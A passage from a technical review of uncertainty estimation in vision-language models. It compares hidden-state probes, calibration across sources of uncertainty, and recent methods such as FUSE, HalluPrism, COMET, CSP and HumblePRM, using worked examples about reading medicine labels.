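| MM-UPD, swapped images | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| UNK-VQA | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| VAD-R | 0.48 | 0.47 |

A hidden-state probe that scores 0.85 on TUBench's ordinary photographs may have learned how the questions are phrased and nothing about the photographs. Phrasing would not help it with blank cells, and a probe trained on blank cells would instead learn to spot blanks. A transfer study should therefore report question-only and image-only baselines for both the training set and the test set. The four TRAPSBench sets avoid half of this problem by design, because the items in each pair share either the question or the video.

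### When probes fail even on their own dataset

Phrasing can't explain the failure on UNK-VQA, where both baselines are at chance. Kim and colleagues studied this dataset with InstructBLIP, a VLM from 2023, and found almost no signal even without a change of source. They tried confidence, entropy, CLIP's image-question match, detection of the relevant objects, and probes on the model's internal representations. Every AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.54. The CLIP match was nominally the best at 0.543, but its lead over confidence, at 0.539, was well within chance.

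More powerful probes didn't help. A small neural network reached 0.77 on its training items and 0.51 on the test items, so it had mostly memorised the training set. A system that used the model's confidence to decide which questions to answer could answer only 57 of the 2,000 test items if it had to keep unanswerable questions to 30% of those it answered.

The test of visual dependence also failed to detect unanswerable questions. Covering the relevant part of the image lowered confidence much more than covering a random part, but the size of the drop had an AUROC of 0.500 as a sign of answerability. A model asked whether a medicine is safe for a particular child may rely heavily on the label, so its confidence will drop when the label is covered, even though the label alone can't settle the question. The AUROC also reflects how well the procedure found regions to cover, because the program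 found one for only 55% of the items and recorded no change for the others.

An old model is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In He and Chen's tests on UNK-VQA, semantic entropy and VL-Uncertainty, neither of which needs a trained probe, scored 0.51 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The labels are a more likely common cause, since crowd workers often found the edited questions answerable and the reasons they gave matched the edits only loosely.

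Where Kim and colleagues probed the model may also matter. They probed a representation of the question and the output of the module that passes image features to the language model, whereas He and Chen found the clearest separation in the later layers of the language model. Training and testing the same late-layer probe on UNK-VQA would help show whether the labels or the choice of layer is responsible.

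Even a probe that passed all these tests would give a single number, whatever the source of the uncertainty. To distinguish a thumb covering a bottle's label from a question about the wrong bottle, researchers would need training labels that name the source, or a different kind of probe that attributes an error to a stage of processing.

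## What one score can decide, and when the source must be named

A single score is enough for a system that can only answer or abstain, because it needs only an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. A system that can also request another photograph or look something up must identify the source of its uncertainty.

### Detection, calibration and identification

A score meant to cover every source of uncertainty may have to do three jobs. Detection means confidence falls whenever any of the sources is present. Calibration within each source means confidence matches accuracy for each source taken separately, such as blurred photographs or ambiguous questions. Identification means the score takes different values for different sources, so that a program can distinguish a blurred label from a false premise.

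The VLM-UQBench results showed that detection is uneven, but even reliable detection wouldn't guarantee calibration. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.95 on clean items and drops to 0.5 both on blurred photographs and on questions with a false premise, where the model should reject the premise.

| Items | Confidence | Right | Error in the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 blurred photographs | 0.5 | 80 | 0.3 too low |
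| 100 false premises | 0.5 | 20 | 0.3 too high |
| All 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 |

The calibration error is 0 for the whole set and 0.3 for each source. Rescaling can't fix this, because the same 0.5 would have to become 0.8 for some items and 0.2 for others. The overall calibration also depends on the mix of sources. If 150 of the 200 items were blurred photographs, 65% of the answers would be right and a score of 0.5 would be too low overall.

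Calibrating the score within each source doesn't make it identify the source either. If the model were right on half the items from each of two sources, a score of 0.5 would be accurate for both but would not distinguish them.

### When the only choice is to answer or abstain

Suppose a right answer carries no penalty, a wrong one carries a penalty of 10 and abstaining carries a penalty of 4. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average penalty for answering is $10(1-p)$, so the system should answer when $p$ is above 0.6. This rule doesn't depend on the source of the uncertainty, so a single score is enough as long as $p$ is accurate and the penalty for abstaining is the same whatever the source.

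In the example above, a system that relied on the score of 0.5 would abstain on all 200 items, for a total penalty of 800. With scores of 0.8 for blurred photographs and 0.2 for false premises, it would answer the blurred items, with a penalty of 200 for 20 errors, and abstain on the rest, with a penalty of 400, for a total of 600. The better score has to take the source of uncertainty into account, but it is still a single number for each item.

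Zhang and Carlone (2026), in *FUSE*, designed a score for this kind of decision that combines uncertainty estimates from the input and the output. The input estimate uses CLIP's vectors for the image and the question. A trained Gaussian process, a model that returns a spread as well as a mean, turns each vector into a distribution, and wider distributions mean more uncertainty. For the output estimate, the VLM answers 50 times, and a program measures the volume spanned by the answers' hidden states, giving more weight to answers to which the VLM assigned low probability.

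If $m_0$ is the estimate from the input, with variance $\sigma_0^2$, and $\hat u$ is the estimate from the answers, with variance $\sigma_r^2$, the combined estimate is

$$m = \frac{m_0/\sigma_0^2 + \hat u/\sigma_r^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/\sigma_r^2}.$$

The final score is the combined estimate plus a multiple of the remaining standard deviation. Suppose the input and answer estimates have variances of 0.04 and 0.01. An input estimate of 0.2 and an answer estimate of 0.8 then combine to 0.68, and so do estimates of 0.8 and 0.65, so the final score doesn't show which estimate was higher.

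With LLaVA-1.5-13B, the score separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.883, 0.761 and 0.796 on three VQA datasets. UMPIRE, the score by Lau and colleagues that uses the variety of answers without a separate estimate from the input, reached 0.862, 0.750 and 0.773. The difference of 0.01 to 0.02 roughly indicates how much the input estimate adds. The two estimates also overlap, since a smudged label or an ambiguous question can make the answers vary.

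Zhang and Carlone set one threshold on 500 questions with known answers, as high as possible while keeping errors to at most 20% of the answers given. This limit applies only to the overall error rate. For example, a system that answers 90 blurred items with 5 errors and 10 false-premise questions with 9 errors meets the limit, with an error rate of 14%. Zhang and Carlone also report a calibration error of about 0.04 for whole datasets, but the error could be larger for individual sources.

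### What the right remedy is worth

An app that reads medicine labels can answer, abstain, try a remedy or correct a false premise. In the table below, the model again has an even chance of being right. A remedy that takes some effort has a penalty of 1, and if it doesn't help, the app then abstains, bringing the total to 5. Correcting a false premise has no penalty, but telling a user that a real warning doesn't exist has a penalty of 10, like any other wrong answer.

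| Action | Blurred label | Two bottles | Unfamiliar abbreviation | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Abstain | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask for a new photograph | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask which bottle | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Look it up | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Correct the premise | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the four sources are equally likely and the app can't distinguish them, no fixed action has a lower average loss than abstaining, which averages 4. If the app can identify the source, the average loss falls to 0.75.

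The remedies also need different thresholds. If the label is blurred with probability $s$, asking for a new photograph has an expected loss of $5 - 4s$, which is lower than the loss from abstaining once $s$ exceeds 0.25. If a premise is false with probability $s$, correcting it has an expected loss of $10(1-s)$, which is lower than the loss from abstaining only when $s$ exceeds 0.6. A threshold on the probability of a right answer can't replace these two, because that probability is 0.5 in every column.

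With only one score, the app could try the remedies in turn and check whether confidence rises after each. In this example, that would take 1, 2, 3 or 3 attempts depending on the source, or 2.25 on average. The last source also takes 3 because only the false premise remains after three failed attempts. One score can provide part of the benefit, but some users would have to take photographs that can't help.

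### A text-only test with matched questions

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, chose three sources of uncertainty for text-only models because each calls for a different action. If a model lacks a fact, the system should abstain or look it up. If a question is too vague, the system should ask the user. If a question has several right answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", the model can give one, even if its samples disagree.

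The dataset contains 539 sets of three related questions. For each set, GPT-5 rewrote a question with several answers into one version with a single right answer, one that accepts any of the answers, and one that leaves out the details needed to answer it. Human annotators checked and corrected the results. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio (1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one), averaged over five language models.

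| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus vague questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |

All sixteen scores did worse when any source other than missing knowledge was present. Semantic density was the best score for questions with one right answer, but it was among the worse ones when all three kinds were mixed.

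Mixing question types could cause part of the drop in the mixed sets, even if a score ranks answers well within each type, because the same score may correspond to different error rates for different types. Mixing can't explain the drop on questions with several right answers, because Goloburda and colleagues also tested those separately. On vague questions, they counted a request for clarification as right and any specific answer as wrong. A model that confidently asks for clarification should therefore get a low uncertainty score, even though the question is unclear.

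### Changing the input to diagnose an error

One way to identify a source is to change the input in several ways and compare the effects. Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *HalluPrism*, compute three numbers for each answer:

1. $V$ measures sensitivity to image quality. The model answers again with a blurred, a cropped, a darkened and a noisy copy of the image. $V$ is 0.6 times the share of answers that change, plus 0.4 times twice the average change in confidence, with the doubled change capped at 1.
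2. $L$ measures how much confidence remains without the image. It is the confidence with a blank image divided by the original confidence, capped at 1.
3. $A$ measures problems in linking the question to the image. It rises if the answer or its confidence changes when another prompt asks the model to check the image. For questions about relations, it also rises if the answer stays the same after "left" becomes "right".

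Suppose the model reads "10 ml" with a confidence of 0.8. Across the four altered copies, one answer changes and confidence shifts by 0.15 on average, so $V$ is 0.15 + 0.12 = 0.27. With a blank image, the model answers "5 ml" with a confidence of 0.6, so $L$ is 0.75 even though the answer has changed. If the checking prompt doesn't change the answer but lowers confidence to 0.7, $A$ is 0.10.

The largest number does not necessarily identify the cause. $L$ was the largest for 99.7% of 58,440 answers from four VLMs on four datasets. This share fell to 51.6% when Prakash and colleagues counted retained confidence only if the answer also stayed the same.

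They also damaged the image, the language input or the link between question and image more severely, and checked whether the matching number changed most. It did in 18 of 48 tests, compared with the 16 expected from picking one of the three numbers at random. The result was better for image damage, at 11 of 16, but the number could still change in the wrong direction. For Qwen3-VL on HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images, damaging the image lowered $V$ by 0.09. This may be the same problem as with blurring an already blurred photograph.

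Using the three numbers together raised the AUROC for predicting the type of failure from 0.78 with confidence alone to 0.95. But the failure labels depend heavily on the dataset. For example, errors on POPE count as object errors, and errors on VizWiz count as answerability errors. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising the dataset. Adding $V$, $L$ and $A$ to a classifier that already had the dataset, the model and the confidence raised the AUROC by only 0.005, although macro-F1, which weights all failure types equally, rose from 0.71 to 0.78.

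HallusionBench gives better evidence than VizWiz because it contains several types of failure. On HallusionBench, the AUROC rose from 0.634 to 0.769. The rise on VizWiz was slightly smaller, from 0.707 to 0.817. If all VizWiz errors share one label, the gain there is mainly in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Prakash and colleagues also tried three fixed formulas that lower the original confidence when $V$, $L$ or $A$ is high. All three separated right from wrong answers less well than the original confidence did, and for Qwen3-VL even the best one lowered the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.73. One formula multiplies confidence by 1 minus the largest of $V$, $L$ and $A$, which gives almost every answer a score near zero because $L$ is usually close to 1. The VizWiz result suggests that a trained combination could do better, a question they leave open.

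Choosing a correction prompt to match the diagnosis had mixed results. Average accuracy was 76.6% without any correction, 75.7% with one general correction prompt for every item and 75.9% with matched prompts. The matched prompts did less damage in some settings. On spatial questions, the general prompt turned 15.5% of Qwen3-VL's right answers into wrong ones, while the matched prompts turned 2.7%. The diagnosis takes seven or eight passes through the model, and there is no firm human standard for judging it. When three people labelled the causes of 200 answers, their agreement was low (kappa 0.236, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

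### Failing to see or failing to know

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, study questions that need both recognition and outside knowledge, such as which country a pictured building is in. They label each item by testing the VLM in steps:

1. They ask whether the image shows the correct entity, and then ask about three wrong ones. The model recognises the entity if it says yes only to the correct one.
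2. If it recognises the entity, they degrade the image until it no longer does. That copy becomes an example of missing visual evidence.
3. With the original image of a recognised entity, they check whether the model answers the factual question.
4. If the answer is wrong, they name the entity in the question. A right answer now means that the model had the fact but couldn't reach it from the image. Another wrong answer counts as an unknown fact.

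They then trained probes on four VLMs to predict these outcomes before the model answers. Some probes use the hidden state at the last image token, and others use the states of the last eight prompt tokens. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve in percent, which is much the same as average precision. The last column shows the best of the standard uncertainty scores, chosen afterwards for each model.

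| Decision | Guessing | Last image token | End of the prompt | Best uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the entity recognised? | 74.5 | 86.7 | 79.4 | 77.7 |
| Degraded image or unknown entity? | 31.4 | 97.0 | 65.9 | 34.0 |
| Is the answer right, once the entity is recognised? | 29.6 | 36.0 | 62.7 | 31.4 |
| Unknown fact or one it can't reach? | 49.8 | 33.2 | 52.3 | 52.4 |

The second row is the most relevant to identification. Uncertainty scores computed from the answer hardly distinguished a degraded photograph from an unknown entity, while a probe on the hidden state at the last image token did so almost perfectly. But all the examples of missing visual evidence came from artificial damage, so the probe may have learned to detect that damage. Vo and colleagues call this part a controlled stress test and don't claim that it covers natural occlusion, cropping or odd viewpoints.

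The differences between the two kinds of probe make sense because a language model computes each token's state only from the tokens before it. If the image comes before the question, the last image token can't contain information about the question. The end of the prompt can, which would explain why it predicts much better whether the factual answer will be right. Neither probe helped decide whether a fact was unknown or out of reach. The 33.2 in that row is so far below chance that it may reflect a problem with the comparison.

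In a final experiment, GPT-5 helped the model by repairing the image, identifying the entity, rewriting the question or supplying facts, depending on the predicted label. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points compared with no help. Most of the gain usually came from supplying facts, and doing that for every question might have worked nearly as well, so the experiment doesn't show how much the labels contributed.

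### Separating the question from the image

Chun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *COMET*, split uncertainty into the number of answers that a question allows and the number that remain plausible once the image is known. For a question with $K$ equally likely candidate answers, a VLM judges how well each one fits the image. If $Z_1$ is the average of these match probabilities and $Z_2$ is the average of their squares, the uncertainty is

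$$u = \log K + (2\log Z_1 - \log Z_2).$$

The first term depends only on the question. For "What is the dose?", with candidate answers of 5, 10, 15 and 20 ml, the terms are as follows.

| Label | Match probabilities | Question term | Image term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly "10 ml" | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Smudged, 10 or 15 ml | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1.39 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| All four doses, for different ages | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
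| No dose on the label | 0.05 each | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |

In the first three rows, $u$ is the logarithm of the number of plausible doses. The last two rows have the same score because multiplying all the match probabilities by a constant leaves the image term unchanged. So the formula can't distinguish a label that every candidate fits from one that none fits. $Z_1$ would distinguish them, since it is 1 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

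The two terms also do not match the sources of uncertainty. A high question term means that many answers are possible, which is true of both a clear question about a dose and a confusing question. Blur, occlusion and two bottles in view can all raise the image term.

Chun and colleagues collected candidate answers from similar questions in existing datasets and trained a small network to predict the terms from the image and question. The network needs no generated answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.686 with the question term alone, 0.780 with the image term alone and 0.798 with both.

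The method depends on a second stage of training on answers labelled right or wrong, partly from the same datasets as the tests. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the average was 0.592 without this stage and 0.798 with it. A network trained directly on the same labelled answers, without the decomposition, reached 0.775. The second stage also rewards only the ranking given by the combined score, so it does not ensure that the two terms keep their original meanings.

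*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) keeps both a score and a description of the uncertainty in text-only reasoning models. It uses sets of words to define directions in the hidden states for ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty, and measures how strongly each reasoning token points along them. Adding these directions to the hidden states could make a model hesitate on simple questions, which shows that they affect the output. Testing whether they also identify the source of uncertainty requires questions for which that source is already known.

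### Does training on damaged pictures teach caution?

Another approach is to train a VLM to state better confidence. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, do this with a method called CSP. A program finds the object that a question is about, outlines it and adds noise only inside the outline. The amount of noise depends on a target confidence $c$ between 0% and 100%:

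$$T_c = T_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{c}{100}\right),$$

where $T_c$ is the number of noise steps. At 100% the object is untouched, and at 0% it gets the most noise. The model learns to state $c$ when asked how certain it is of an answer. A second training stage teaches it to prefer $c$ to $100\% - c$, although at 50% these are the same number.

The target confidence reflects how much noise the program added, not how often the model is right. In an invented example, the program can add noise in up to 500 steps, each replacing 1% of the image's variance. A target of 60% means 200 steps, after which the object keeps about 37% of its contrast. A model may still recognise a dog in such an image every time but would be unable to read small print, so a stated confidence of 60% would be too low for the dog and too high for the print.

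Zhao and colleagues report better calibration on POPE and AMBER without a loss of accuracy. These benchmarks ask about ordinary images, so the training affected more than the model's response to noise. It may have taught the model to notice weak evidence of any kind, or only to be less confident in general. Lower confidence alone would reduce the calibration error of an overconfident model. If confidence scores also ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably, that would be evidence against this explanation, but tests on objects still wouldn't show whether the model is more careful with ambiguous questions.

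In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) object that CSP ties confidence to damaged pixels, but even a perfectly sharp image can leave a question open. Their examples include unlabelled capsules, which could be vitamins or illegal drugs however sharp the image is.

Their method divides a response into a description of the image, a judgement of whether the evidence is sufficient, and a final reply. They trained a small reward model on 3,000 such responses, half of them about ambiguous images. Some responses misdescribed the image, and others described it correctly but drew an overconfident conclusion. The reward model learned to score each step separately, and they then used its scores to train a VLM. For comparison, they trained a second reward model on the same responses to score only the final reply.

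Reddy and colleagues tested the VLMs on 931 image-question pairs that three commercial models had all classified as ambiguous. GPT-5.4 scored the replies under two rubrics. Both cover replies that decline because the image is unclear, and the second also covers clear, harmless images.

| VLM | Reward | Ambiguous, first rubric | Ambiguous, second rubric | Clear and harmless, second rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
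| Qwen 3.5 2B | None | 48.7% | 21.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Final reply | 48.3% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | Each step | 61.6% | 91.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | None | 59.0% | 12.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Final reply | 55.4% | 28.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Each step | 63.6% | 38.8% | 1.8% |

Rewarding each step gave the highest rate of abstention on ambiguous images under both rubrics, and the increase was mostly confined to those images. But the size of the effect is unclear because the two rubrics give such different results. For Qwen, rewarding only the final reply didn't change abstention under one rubric and raised it by 51 percentage points under the other. Each result comes from a single training run, and no humans checked the ambiguity labels or the scoring.

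These results don't test the objection to CSP, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained with CSP. Both reward models learned from the same ambiguous images, so the difference between them shows the value of marking each step, not of replacing noise with natural ambiguity. A direct test would be to train one copy of a VLM on noisy objects and another on sharp but ambiguous images, then compare the two on both kinds of image, on questions with false premises and on clean items. Several sources shared a direction in TRAPSBench, which is some reason to expect that caution learned from one source could carry over to another.
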